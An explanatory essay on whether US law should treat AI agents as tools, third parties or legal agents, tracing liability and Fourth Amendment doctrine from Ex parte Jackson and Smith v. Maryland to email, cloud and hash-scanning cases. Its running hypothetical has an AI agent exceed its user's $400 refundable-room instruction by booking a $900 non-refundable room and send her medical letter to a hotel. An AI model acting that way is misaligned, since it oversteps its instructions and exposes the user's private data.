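# Whether the law should treat an AI agent as a tool, a third party or an agent

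## What is being classified, and why the label matters

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes steps towards a goal, such as browsing, buying or sending messages. It can book a hotel rather than just recommend one, as a chatbot might. To do this, it needs access to private accounts and documents, and it deals with strangers while the user does something else. US law has no settled category for such software. It could be a tool, which has no legal standing of its own and whose acts count as those of whoever uses or supplies it. It could also be a third party, meaning some kind of outsider, or something like a human agent, such as a broker, who acts for somebody else and can commit that person to a deal. The choice affects who pays when the software causes harm and whether the police can obtain what the user told it.

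### The software and the people around it

Definitions of AI agents differ in detail. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US government's standards institute, describes an AI agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. Scaffolding is ordinary program code that passes the model's output to a browser, a mailbox or a payment service and feeds the result back so the model can produce the next step. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* distinguishes AI agents from "agentic AI", which it defines as systems in which several AI agents work together on a task.

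*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) set entry tests for its catalogue of 30 products rather than choosing a definition of an AI agent. A product had to work with little supervision, break a high-level goal into steps, change things outside itself and cope with vague instructions. In practice, this meant it had to be able to make at least three tool calls without help and to alter data on a computer as well as read it.

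For legal purposes, the similarities between AI agents matter more than their differences. The user names a result and the software chooses how to achieve it. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on AI and the law of agency, says users "delegate outcomes, not just clicks". Someone who clicks a button marked "pay $900" has plainly chosen to pay $900, but it is less clear that someone who asked for a hotel room has. Most of the legal trouble starts when the software does something the user did not clearly choose.

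An AI agent's work usually involves four parties. The user is the person or business that gives the AI agent its task. The provider is the company that runs the AI agent and keeps its records, and the developer is the company that trained the underlying model. The counterparty is the outsider the AI agent deals with for the user, such as a shop or a hotel.

One company can be both provider and developer, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT Agent. But Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the products in their catalogue depend on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so many providers run their software on another company's model. HubSpot, which sells marketing software, also lets its business customers configure AI agents that run on OpenAI's models, and neither HubSpot nor the customer fully controls or sees what the other has contributed. *AI Agents are not ready* adds to the parties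 involved the company that runs the model's computations and the suppliers of outside tools and data. An injured person may therefore have five or six parties to blame.

The counterparty may not know that it is dealing with an AI agent. Staufer and colleagues studied 30 products and, for 21 of them, found no documented practice of telling users or outsiders by default that they are dealing with AI. Six products present themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would.

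These roles depend on who set the task. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives the example of a traveller who tells Alaska Airlines' own AI agent to find a cheap flight. The traveller is an outsider dealing with the airline, however helpful the software is. Engineers also use "user" more loosely than lawyers can. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), for example, counts an AI agent as a user when it sends a request to another AI agent. Software has no money to pay damages, so a court has to trace the chain of requests back to a person or a business.

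### Ana's booking

Ana uses a hosted AI agent, one that runs at least partly on its provider's servers. A different company developed the model. She gives the AI agent access to her email and payment card and tells it to book a refundable hotel room for at most $400. It books a non-refundable room for $900 and sends the hotel a medical letter it found in her email. Later the police ask the provider for the agent records, meaning the prompts, outputs, memories and action logs that the AI agent left on the provider's systems.

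AI agents already make purchases. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, cite a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. Some products stop for approval before a payment, but Staufer and colleagues found that users of Perplexity's Comet, an AI-driven web browser, could not easily step in once a task had begun. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) lists payment information and email credentials among the things an AI agent needs for its work.

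When Ana's AI agent shared the medical letter with a hotel, it breached what privacy scholars call "contextual integrity" by moving information from a setting where it belonged to one where it didn't. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that an assistant booking a medical appointment may need to pass on the user's medical history but should not disclose their finances.

A provider can receive far more than the user's typed instructions. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes a federal appeals court on how Comet's assistant shops on Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to go next. An assistant that worked this way in Ana's inbox could send the provider a picture of her medical letter before anyone at the hotel had seen it.

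### "Agent" in computing and "agent" in law

The term "AI agent" comes from computer science and has no legal meaning. In the standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that can perceive its environment through sensors and act on it through effectors. A robot vacuum cleaner meets this definition, which does not require anyone to agree to anything.

In law, an agent is a person who has agreed to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control, and who can bind the principal. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, take this definition from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US case law, and compare it with the textbook definition in computer science. On their account, a computer scientist's agent is an instrument that adds to what people can do, while a legal agent extends the principal's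 legal personality. Software cannot consent to act for a principal, and the usual means of keeping a legal agent honest, such as lawsuits and lost pay, do not work on it.

Some lawyers think it is more than a coincidence that engineers and lawyers both use the word "agent". Desai and Riedl quote a call, from a podcast interview with the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, "to take seriously the word agent in its legal and social sense". They accept that brokers and AI agents both work from incomplete instructions and can do damage when they fill the gaps, but they call it a mistake to equate the two. They would use agency law by analogy, as a list of harms to design against. That seems the safer starting point, since an engineer's choice of noun cannot create a legal relationship. Whether the analogy is good enough for a court to apply some of the same rules is a separate, open question.

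*Agents Aren't Agents* capitalises the legal word to keep the two senses apart. The title of Gray (2024), *Is Google a State Agent?*, uses "agent" in another sense, from constitutional law, where the issue is whether a private company is acting for the government.

### Who answers for what the software did

The outcome of a dispute over the $900 depends on attribution, which means legally treating what an AI agent did as the act of a person or company. The two bodies of law that matter most come mainly from the states and their courts.

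A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce. If the booking counts as Ana's own agreement, she owes the hotel $900 even if she was careful and the software made a mistake. She also has a contract with the provider, normally the terms of service she accepted, which may limit what she can recover from it. Desai and Riedl expect such terms to say that the software isn't guaranteed to work perfectly, as the terms for other software do.

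Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the careless party owed a duty. It belongs to tort law, the law of civil wrongs outside contract. To claim negligence, Ana needs facts that she does not yet have. The model may have misread "at most $400", which would suggest that the developer was at fault. Or the provider's scaffolding may have dropped the limit between the instruction and the payment page, which would suggest that the provider was. Ana may be unable to tell which happened without the same logs that the police want.

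### What happens to what it was told and recorded

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. If a government intrusion counts as a search under the amendment, the police usually need a warrant. A judge issues one only if the police show probable cause, roughly a solid factual reason to expect evidence of a crime in the place they want to search. Prosecutors and government agencies can often send a subpoena, a formal demand for documents or testimony, without asking a judge first, and they usually need only show that the material is relevant to an investigation. For Ana, the difference is whether a judge reviews the government's reasons before the provider hands over her records.

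With few exceptions, the amendment restrains only the government. Hotel staff who read Ana's medical letter do not violate the amendment, though other privacy laws may apply to them.

A constitutional rule also differs from a statute, which is a law that a legislature passes and can later amend or repeal. Congress cannot reduce the Fourth Amendment's protection by statute, but it can add protection and impose duties on private companies. The Stored Communications Act, a federal statute from 1986, does both for some kinds of electronic data. So a court could decide that the Constitution does not protect Ana's records and still find that a statute requires a warrant, if the statute covers this kind of company and record.

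The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* suggests that police have already sought chatbot users' data from AI companies. How far the Fourth Amendment protects that data may depend on the third-party doctrine, the US rule that people generally lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to others. In 2026, *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, still described protection for AI chats as an open question.

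### Who the "third party" is

In agency law, the third party is the counterparty, which in Ana's case is the hotel. In data law, a third party is an outsider to whom someone has disclosed information, and when the police seek records, the obvious candidate is the provider. Engineers use the term differently. *AudAgent* (2025), a paper on auditing AI agents' privacy practices, warns that an AI agent might forward sensitive data to "third-party tools", meaning outside services that the software uses while it works.

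Arguments about blame involve a different idea, the separate actor, which is responsible for its own acts, so its user and provider may not be. Air Canada made a version of this argument after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could have a discount. The Canadian tribunal that heard the case said the airline was suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the argument. Calling software a third party in this sense would shield the company behind it, whereas calling it a third party in the data sense would not reduce the company's liability and could cause the user to lose her privacy.

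Even within data law, "third party" can mean the software or the company that provides it, and the results differ. If the provider is the third party, it matters what reaches its servers, who can read it there and on what terms. If the software were the third party, Ana would have disclosed her letter the moment the AI agent opened it, even if the whole program ran on her own laptop and no company received a copy. That reading is hard to defend because it would treat using one's own computer as disclosure. Real products often run only partly on the user's device. *AudAgent*, for example, assumes control software on the device and a model in the cloud.

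Blame and records are separate matters, so one label need not settle both. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet's shopping assistant under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, and won an early order against it. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the order. The judges wrote that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the users, not Perplexity, had probably accessed Amazon's computers (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

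The judges ruled only on the meaning of "access" in that statute and expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. Calling the assistant a tool also did not decide whether the police would need a warrant to obtain the screenshots, which went to Perplexity's servers regardless of who did the accessing.

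## Letters, telephones and bank records

Ana's provider sits between her and the hotel, much as the post office and the telephone company sat between people and those they wrote to or called. US judges worked out the privacy rules for those older services in earlier cases, and a dispute over Ana's records would start from those cases.

### Sealed letters and tapped wires

In 1877 a man named Jackson mailed a lottery circular in an envelope, although Congress had banned such circulars from the mail. A federal court fined him $100 and jailed him until he paid, and he asked the Supreme Court to release him. In *Ex parte Jackson* (1878), Justice Stephen Field accepted that Congress could decide what the mail would carry but limited how officials could enforce the ban. They needed a warrant to open a sealed letter, just as if the sender had kept it at home. Without one, they could examine only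 its "outward form and weight". Newspapers and pamphlets, which senders left open to inspection, had no such protection.

So giving a letter to a carrier was not the same as showing it to him. But Field wrote that the government could prove an offence through the recipient, or through "agents depositing them in the post-office". An assistant who knew what was in the envelope could testify about it, even though the postal clerk could not open it.

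Unlike sealed letters, telephone calls at first had no Fourth Amendment protection. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court found no search when federal agents tapped a bootlegging ring's telephone lines without trespassing on its members' property. Caminker (2019) explains in *Location Tracking and Digital Data* that the Court took the amendment to cover only physical intrusions on a person or on material things such as a house or papers. Chief Justice William Howard Taft distinguished letters because the government itself took custody of the mail. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that the amendment covered unjustified intrusions on privacy "whatever the means employed".

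The Court accepted Brandeis's view in *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had fixed a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth and recorded Charles Katz's side of his calls. The Court held that this was a search, although nobody had entered the booth. Courts still use the test from Justice John Marshall Harlan's concurrence, which requires that the person actually expect privacy and that society be prepared to accept the expectation as reasonable. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a decision about phone-location records, the Court called Brandeis's dissent "vindicated".

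In *Katz*, the Court also said that the Fourth Amendment does not protect what a person "knowingly exposes to the public." The Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment Third-Party Doctrine* traces the later rulings on banks and telephone companies to that idea.

### Confidants who could talk

A separate line of cases dealt with informants. In *The Case for the Third-Party Doctrine*, the law professor Orin Kerr (2009) traces this line to the case of a man named Lee, who sold opium from his laundry. Lee talked about it to a friend, Poy, who was wearing a wire. In 1952 the Court found no violation, because Lee had misplaced his trust in Poy.

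In *Hoffa v. United States* (1966), the best-known of these cases, Teamsters president Jimmy Hoffa confided in a colleague called Partin, who was secretly working for the police and later testified. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect "a wrongdoer's misplaced belief" that the person he confides in will keep quiet. In *United States v. White* (1971), the informant carried a hidden radio transmitter while agents listened in. A plurality of four justices thought the transmitter made no constitutional difference, since the informant could have repeated the conversation anyway. Justice Harlan dissented, arguing that judges should not just list the risks people run without examining "the desirability of saddling them upon society".

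These rulings depend on ordinary facts about people. Partin heard what Hoffa said, understood it and decided to pass it on. Hoffa had chosen to confide in Partin, and could have confided in someone else or nobody. The Court then applied the same reasoning to companies, where much of this was no longer true.

### A distillery and a threatening caller

In January 1973 firefighters at a burning warehouse in Kathleen, Georgia, found a 7,500-gallon distillery and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey. Mitch Miller was renting the warehouse. Two weeks later Treasury agents served grand jury subpoenas on the presidents of his two banks. Bank staff showed the agents his records on microfilm and gave them copies of cheques, deposit slips and statements. Nobody told Miller. He later argued that the subpoenas were defective because a prosecutor, not a court, had issued them.

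In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Miller had no Fourth Amendment interest in his bank records, so any defect in the subpoenas for them did not matter. They were the banks' own business records, and the banks were parties to the transactions. The majority added that even the original cheques were not "confidential communications", because Miller had voluntarily given the information to the banks, whose employees saw it in the ordinary course of business. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep such records, but the majority held that this did not change the result.

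Three years later the Court applied the same reasoning to dialled telephone numbers. A man robbed Patricia McDonough in Baltimore on 5 March 1976, and she then received threatening calls from a man who said he was the robber. During one call he told her to step onto her porch, and she saw the 1975 Monte Carlo she had described to police drive slowly past. Police traced a matching car to Michael Lee Smith. At their request, and without a warrant, the telephone company installed a pen register at its central office to record the numbers he dialled. It recorded a call to McDonough that same day. Police used this and other evidence to get a warrant to search his home, where they found a phone book with the page turned down at her name. According to the Supreme Court, the trial court convicted him and he received a six-year sentence.

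In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held by five to three that using a pen register at the phone company to record the numbers Smith dialed was not a search. The Court reasoned that Smith had voluntarily conveyed the numbers to the company and so had taken the risk that it would reveal them to the police.

### The argument and its premises

Under the third-party doctrine that emerged from these two cases, a customer who voluntarily conveys information to a company takes the risk that the company will pass it on. The Court concluded that the customer therefore keeps no reasonable expectation of privacy in that information, so the Fourth Amendment does not apply.

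The premise about conveyance is true, but if sending something through a company's wires were enough to lose protection, telephone conversations would have none. Justice Potter Stewart pointed out in his *Smith* dissent that conversations also travel through company equipment, and that the company could record them. The Court had nonetheless protected Katz's words. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that privacy is not "a discrete commodity, possessed absolutely or not at all", and that people who tell a bank or telephone company something for a limited business purpose need not expect it to be passed on to others. The law professor Neil Richards similarly argues that trusted intermediaries in a digital world are very different from mere "third parties".

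The claim that customers convey the information voluntarily is more doubtful. Justice William Brennan's dissent in *Miller* quoted the California Supreme Court, which had decided a similar case the other way under its state constitution in 1974. The California court said that telling a bank about one's finances is "not entirely volitional", because nobody can take part in modern economic life without an account, and that a customer's bank records add up to "a virtual current biography". Marshall similarly argued that Hoffa could decide whom to trust, but someone who needed to make a call had to give the number to the telephone company.

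The *Smith* majority replied that callers know the phone company can record the numbers they dial, because their bills list long-distance calls and most phone books say the company can help trace nuisance calls. This is evidence that callers knew about the recording, but it does not show that they had a choice, so it does not answer the objection.

Even Kerr concedes that assumption of risk is "a result rather than a rationale". A person has to bear the risk of disclosure only if the Constitution offers no protection, which is the question in dispute. Marshall warned that if privacy depended on the risks people know about, the government could reduce it by announcing that it would monitor random samples of mail. The majority partly acknowledged this problem in a footnote. It wrote that if the government declared on television that officers could enter any home without a warrant, people might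 stop expecting privacy there, and a court would then have to ask what they were entitled to expect. Marshall complained that the majority never explained why it didn't ask the same question about telephone numbers.

Even if all three premises hold, it takes a further step to conclude that the customer has no privacy left in the information, even if the company received it in confidence. Justice Sonia Sotomayor questioned that step in her concurrence in *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which police had tracked a car by GPS for 28 days. She suggested that the Court might need to reconsider the doctrine, which she thought ill suited to an age when people reveal a great deal about themselves to companies while doing everyday tasks. She also wrote that even short-term tracking can yield "a wealth of detail" about someone's family, politics, religion and sex life.

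Kerr counted more than a dozen state supreme courts that had rejected the third-party doctrine under their own constitutions by 2009. The U.S. Supreme Court has since twice refused to extend the doctrine to phone-location records, in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) and *Chatrie*, but has not overruled *Miller* or *Smith*.

### Kerr's defence

Kerr tried to justify the doctrine, which he thought the Court had never done. His main argument is that third parties let criminals hide steps they once had to take in public. Before telephones, a man who wanted to frighten his victim had to go to her street, where any passing officer could watch him without a warrant. With a telephone, he can do it from his living room. Smith apparently did both. If the Fourth Amendment protected the dialled number as well as the home, police could not observe any of the crime without a warrant. Kerr thinks the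 doctrine keeps the balance between privacy and policing roughly where it was before the technology arrived.

Kerr also values the doctrine's clarity. Protection depends on where the information is now, regardless of how it got there. An officer can find out its current location but often can't trace its history. Courts throw out evidence from unlawful searches, so police need to know the rule before they search. Kerr adds that critics overlook other protections, including privacy statutes, legal privileges and the rights of the companies that hold the records.

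Kerr proposed in 2009 to replace the talk of risk with the idea that disclosure to a third party implies consent. Murphy (2009), a direct reply, treats this as one of his main claims. Justice Neil Gorsuch answered plainly in his *Carpenter* dissent that letting someone else hold your papers is not agreeing to a government search of them. Hoffa had at least consented to Partin hearing him, but it is a stretch to say that Miller, by agreeing to bank with two institutions, agreed to let the Treasury read his cheques.

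Kerr's 2025 book, *The Digital Fourth Amendment*, replaces consent with a "disclosure rule", under which shared information becomes the recipient's information too. He traces this rule to *Ex parte Jackson*. The social media company X Corp. disputed that reading in a brief supporting the defendant in *Chatrie*, arguing that *Jackson* involved no third party because the post office was part of the government. *Jackson* is also an awkward source for the doctrine because Field's opinion protected sealed letters even after the sender had handed them over.

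The brief also uses Murphy's objections to the argument about hidden crimes. Third parties create records and witnesses, which help the police, and a warrant is not very hard to get. Many crimes happen in homes, and nobody treats that as a reason to drop the warrant rule for homes. X Corp. argues that courts should enforce a provider's promises, so the government should usually need a warrant if the terms of service guarantee confidentiality.

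X Corp. has an interest in the answer because it holds a great deal of user data, but its rule would at least match what users were told. The *Smith* majority had already resisted a similar idea. It did not want a "crazy quilt" in which constitutional protection varied with a private company's billing practices, and terms of service vary at least as much. Kerr's argument from hidden crimes is strongest on facts like those in *Smith*, where the number replaced something an officer could have seen on the street, and weaker for records that reveal more than any officer could have watched.

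### The operator and the switch

Smith distinguished automatic telephone equipment from a human operator, an argument that bears directly on people's dealings with software. He conceded that a caller who asked an operator to connect him would have no protection for the number. But automatic equipment had connected his call, and he argued that such equipment stores only what someone has programmed it to record. The telephone company did not usually record local calls, and his call to McDonough was local.

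The majority answered that switching equipment is "merely the modern counterpart of the operator" who once connected calls by hand. It would not reach a different result "because the telephone company has decided to automate". The majority also thought it did not matter that the company normally kept no record of such calls, because the company had the facilities to record them and was free to do so.

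The wording of the majority opinion in Smith v. Maryland supports treating the telephone company as the third party and its switch as the way it received the numbers, although the opinion at first seems to make the switch itself a recipient, like the operator it replaced. The majority wrote that Smith conveyed the numbers "to the telephone company" and exposed them to "its equipment". When it discussed the switch's limited memory, it considered what the company could have recorded and treated what the switch actually retained as irrelevant.

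On this reading, *Smith* does not protect Ana's instructions just because no employee of her provider looked at them. If the whole program runs on her laptop, however, the police cannot rely on *Smith*, because no company is in the telephone company's position.

Kerr (2026) argues that whether a search occurs should depend on what information is exposed to human observation, not on how much raw data passes through a filter. Kerr is discussing when the government searches, not when a customer discloses. If courts extended the argument to disclosure, data that only a machine had processed would not yet have reached anyone, which might favour her on the first point, but *Smith* supports the opposite conclusion.

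The comparison with the operator has weaknesses. Smith conceded the point about human operators, so the Court never had to decide it. An operator could also listen to the conversation, yet *Katz* protects conversations, so what a go-between is able to learn cannot settle the matter. The words "free to record" may also limit the ruling, because a provider that has bound itself by contract not to keep a user's instructions is less free than the telephone company was. But the majority's objection to a "crazy quilt" suggests that this distinction would not have persuaded it.

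AI agents differ from the 1976 telephone switch in ways that weaken their users' legal position. Smith could argue that the switch would not normally have kept a record of his call, but an AI agent that leaves records with its provider is closer to a human operator who takes notes.

### What the go-between has to read

The *Smith* majority could rule as it did without overruling *Katz* because a pen register did not pick up the contents of a call or even show whether anyone had answered. Lawyers now distinguish the content of a communication from the routing information that gets it to its destination. *Jackson* drew a similar distinction between what was inside an envelope and the envelope's outward form and weight.

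In his 2025 book, Kerr defends the line by analogy with a face-to-face meeting. An officer in the street could see someone leave home and enter a friend's house but could not hear them talk inside, so he argues that the police should be able to learn without a warrant that two people were in contact, but not what they said. Stewart had already questioned this division in *Smith*, where he wrote that dialled numbers are not without "content" because a list of them could reveal "the most intimate details of a person's life". In *Fourth Amendment Law by Analogy*, a review of Kerr's book, Tokson (2026) argues more broadly that physical comparisons give less guidance as technology moves further from the settings they came from, and that Kerr's reliance on them often leaves online data with too little protection.

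It is hard to separate routing information from content in an instruction to an AI agent. Ana's request for a refundable room at no more than $400 directs the software, as a dialled number directed the telephone exchange, but it also states what she wants and how much she is willing to spend, which is the substance of a message. The exchange could connect a call without using anything the callers said. An AI agent works out the route from the meaning of the request, so without the content there would be nothing to route.

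In the older cases, the closest comparison to Ana's request is probably a cheque. A cheque orders a bank to pay somebody, and the bank has to read it to carry out the order. The *Miller* majority gave the contents of cheques no protection, and a prosecutor could argue that Ana's request should get none either, because she addressed it to the provider's service so that the service would act on it. But the majority also said that courts must examine "the nature of the particular documents". A cheque contains little more than a name, a date and a sum, and a user may tell an AI agent far more than that.

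Ana's medical letter fits the comparison badly. She did not write it as an order to the provider, and it wasn't needed to book a room. It looks more like the sealed letter in *Jackson*. But a postal clerk could deliver that letter without opening it, while an AI agent searching an inbox for travel details has to open messages to find the relevant ones.

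## Email and cloud storage

An email provider holds whole messages, whereas the telephone company in *Smith* recorded only dialled numbers. If *Miller* covered everything a customer gives a company, the police could read anyone's inbox with a subpoena. Federal appeals courts have refused to read *Miller* that broadly, beginning with a fraud case about a herbal supplement.

### The Warshak emails

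Steven Warshak's company sold Enzyte, a pill for men. When customers ordered a free trial, the company kept sending them pills and charging them until they opted out, and at first it didn't tell them this on the phone. A jury convicted Warshak of fraud. He appealed, partly because the government had obtained about 27,000 of his emails without a warrant.

The emails came from NuVox, one of Warshak's internet providers, which normally deleted messages once he had downloaded them. In October 2004 the government asked NuVox to start keeping copies of everything he sent and received, and not to tell him. Investigators collected the copies with a subpoena in January 2005 and a court order in May. Neither required probable cause, and Warshak heard about them only in May 2006.

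The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and three other states, decided the appeal in *United States v. Warshak* (2010). Judge Danny Boggs held that the government had needed a warrant. He compared email to letters and telephone calls. The Fourth Amendment protects both, even though dozens of postal workers may handle a letter, any of whom could open it, and an operator could listen to a call. Boggs reasoned that an email provider is "the functional equivalent of a post office or a telephone company", so its customers should not lose protection by using it.

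The government pointed out that NuVox's terms allowed it to look at customers' information for some purposes. Boggs answered that when the Supreme Court decided *Katz*, telephone companies had a similar right to listen in to stop people misusing their lines. He added that hotel guests keep their privacy even though maids come in to change the towels, and tenants keep theirs even though a handyman comes to fix the tap. The comparison with the post office shows that holding something is different from being told what is in it, and the comparison with rented rooms shows that a customer can let a company in for a limited purpose without letting in the police.

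Boggs distinguished *Miller* partly because emails can contain an unlimited variety of confidential matter, unlike simple business records. He also noted that Miller had given his bank information for the bank to use, whereas NuVox was "an intermediary, not the intended recipient". He allowed that customers might no longer reasonably expect privacy if a provider announced that it would audit, inspect and monitor their mail.

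Warshak won the constitutional argument but still lost the appeal on this point. Courts exclude unlawfully obtained evidence to deter police misconduct, and these investigators had relied in good faith on a federal statute that seemed to permit what they did. Boggs could have ruled on that ground alone, without deciding whether they needed a warrant. He decided the question anyway because, if every court avoided it, the government could keep violating the Constitution whenever a statute appeared to allow it.

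### What the Stored Communications Act unlocks

The Stored Communications Act sorts providers by what they do with a message. An "electronic communication service" lets people send and receive messages, as an ordinary email service does. A "remote computing service" stores or processes data for customers, roughly what people now call the cloud. One company can do both, but it is unsettled whether the company behind an AI agent does either.

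The government's burden rises with the sensitivity of what it wants, at least as Congress saw matters in 1986:

| Legal process | What the government must show | What it unlocks under the Act's text |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Usually just relevance, with no judge's approval beforehand | Basic subscriber details; with notice to the customer, also contents held by a remote computing service or in electronic storage for more than 180 days |
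| Court order | Specific facts giving reasonable grounds to believe the material is relevant to a criminal investigation | The same contents, again with notice; also other records about the customer, such as logs |
| Warrant | Probable cause | All contents, including messages in electronic storage for 180 days or less |

The government can delay the notice for 90 days at a time if it gives a reason. In Warshak's case it let the first delay run out and told him nothing for more than a year.

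Under the 180-day rule, an email could lose its warrant protection once it was more than 180 days old. The government also argued that an email left "electronic storage" as soon as the recipient opened it, so even a new message might need no warrant. That would give people less protection if they read their mail promptly than if they left it unopened. The Ninth Circuit had rejected the government's view in 2004, but Kerr thought the court's reading of the statute "quite implausible".

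In *Warshak*, the Sixth Circuit took away most of the rule's force by holding the Act unconstitutional to the extent that it let the government obtain email contents without a warrant. The court also warned that officers could no longer claim to rely on the Act in good faith. Investigators outside the Sixth Circuit now often seek warrants for older material too. In the investigation that led to the Fourth Circuit's decision in *United States v. Lowers* (2026), a Virginia detective applied for a warrant in May 2020 to search a Google account, eight months after its owner had uploaded the files in question, although a subpoena might have been enough under the Act's text alone.

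### Files in the cloud

The Supreme Court discussed remote storage in *Riley v. California* (2014), which held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest. Chief Justice John Roberts observed that phones also display files kept on remote servers, that owners often do not know where a file is stored, and that the location generally makes little difference. He wrote that using a seized phone to reach those servers would be like finding a key in a suspect's pocket and claiming that it gave police the right to search the suspect's house.

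In *Riley*, the police already had the phone, so the case did not settle how *Miller* applies when they demand cloud files from a company. But the Court said that a file's location makes little difference to its owner, and it would be awkward to then make constitutional protection depend on that location.

In *Lowers*, the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, held that people have the same reasonable expectation of privacy in files in a cloud account as in files in a filing cabinet. The government relied on Google's warning that it might analyse content to detect illegal material. Judge Stephanie Thacker again used the comparison of a hotel, where a sensible guest hides contraband from housekeeping because the staff may report it, but does not expect the police to search the room.

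In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, had reached the same result for Gmail on a narrower ground. Google's terms said only that it "may" review content, and the next sentence asked users not to assume that it did. That wording is a weak basis for a constitutional right, since Google could change one word. Thacker's reasoning is stronger because it would still apply if the terms warned users more plainly. People who know that a company checks their files have not thereby invited the government to do so.

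Other judges give the terms more weight. In 2003 the Eleventh Circuit held that customers lost their privacy in parcels because FedEx had warned that it might open them. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, argues that private contracts cannot define Fourth Amendment rights, because those rights are held against the government. That position would stop a provider's terms from weakening users' rights, but it would also defeat X Corp.'s argument that a provider's promise of confidentiality should require the government to get a warrant.

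### When a provider scans for the police

Google's software compares uploaded files with known images of child sexual abuse, and in 2020 the company sent 547,875 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a clearinghouse that passes them to the police. If Google were acting for the government when it scanned the files, the Fourth Amendment would apply to the scan.

The usual test comes from *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). A private party's search counts as the government's if the party acted as its instrument or agent, which depends on how far the government took part, judged on all the circumstances. Federal rules required railways to test crews for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents, and allowed but did not require tests in some other cases. The Supreme Court treated even the optional tests as government searches. The government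 had removed the legal obstacles to testing, made plain that it wanted the tests, and arranged to share the results. (The Court then upheld the tests as reasonable.)

Google's scanning resembles the optional tests in some ways. Federal law forbids providers to disclose most customer communications but makes an exception for child sexual abuse material, which providers must report if they learn of it. The law does not require them to look for it, and courts in the Second Circuit and elsewhere have given weight to this difference between a duty to report and a duty to search. Google also has its own reasons to scan, since customers would leave a service known for hosting such images. In February 2026 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held unanimously that Google's voluntary scanning did not make it a government agent, according to Courthouse News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court OKs warrantless searches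 of potential child porn* (2026).

The distinction is defensible, but it depends on Congress continuing to let companies decide whether to scan. A law that ordered AI providers to monitor agent records for signs of crime and report what they found would look much more like the compulsory tests in *Skinner*.

In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter matched one of four images attached to an email, and AOL forwarded the whole email to the clearinghouse, where staff opened it and looked at all four attachments. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on the Tenth Circuit, held that the clearinghouse was a governmental entity, or at least the government's agent. It is formally a private charity, but Congress had given it special duties and powers. The Fourth Amendment therefore applied to its staff when they opened the email, even though it had not applied to AOL.

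### Whether a match counts as a look

The scanning software compares hashes, which are short strings of characters that an algorithm calculates from files. Identical files produce identical hashes, and different files almost never share one, but nobody can rebuild a picture from its hash. At Google, a trained reviewer looks at an image once and classifies it. The company stores the hash, apparently without keeping the image, and its computers check new uploads for the same hash. Google often reports a match without anyone opening the new file.

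Police who open that file may rely on the private-search doctrine, which lets officers repeat a private party's search without a warrant but not go beyond it. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx workers opened a damaged package and found bags of white powder. Drug agents could look inside again because they were virtually certain to learn nothing more. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), employees read the explicit labels on misdelivered boxes of film but never managed to watch the films, so the FBI violated the Fourth Amendment by screening them without a warrant.

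Ryan Maher's case fell between these. Google matched an image he had uploaded to his own account, and an investigator opened it without a warrant. Judge Reena Raggi held that the investigator had gone beyond Google's search, because Google's computer had only matched two strings, while the investigator could describe the picture. A Google reviewer had once seen the same image in someone else's file, but this did not help the government. Maher could not have objected to a search of that file, so the review did not remove his rights in his own. His conviction stood because the police had acted in good faith.

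Raggi followed the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021), which vacated the defendant's conviction over a similar search of email attachments. Thacker took the same side in *Lowers*. Google had matched 156 files but opened only 31 of them, and the detective opened at least three of the rest. Thacker also found no evidence in the record that Google's system was reliable. A Google employee stated in an affidavit that the system could match "very similar" images as well as identical ones.

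The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had already ruled the other way, and the Eleventh Circuit joined them in July in *United States v. Brillhart* (2026). Judge Kevin Newsom thought the comparison with film labels was technically wrong. A label describes a film, but software calculates a hash from the file itself, so in his view the hash "is the content". He added that a computer comparing hashes is less likely to confuse two images than a person comparing them by eye. The government's evidence of the system's accuracy in *Brillhart* was uncontested.

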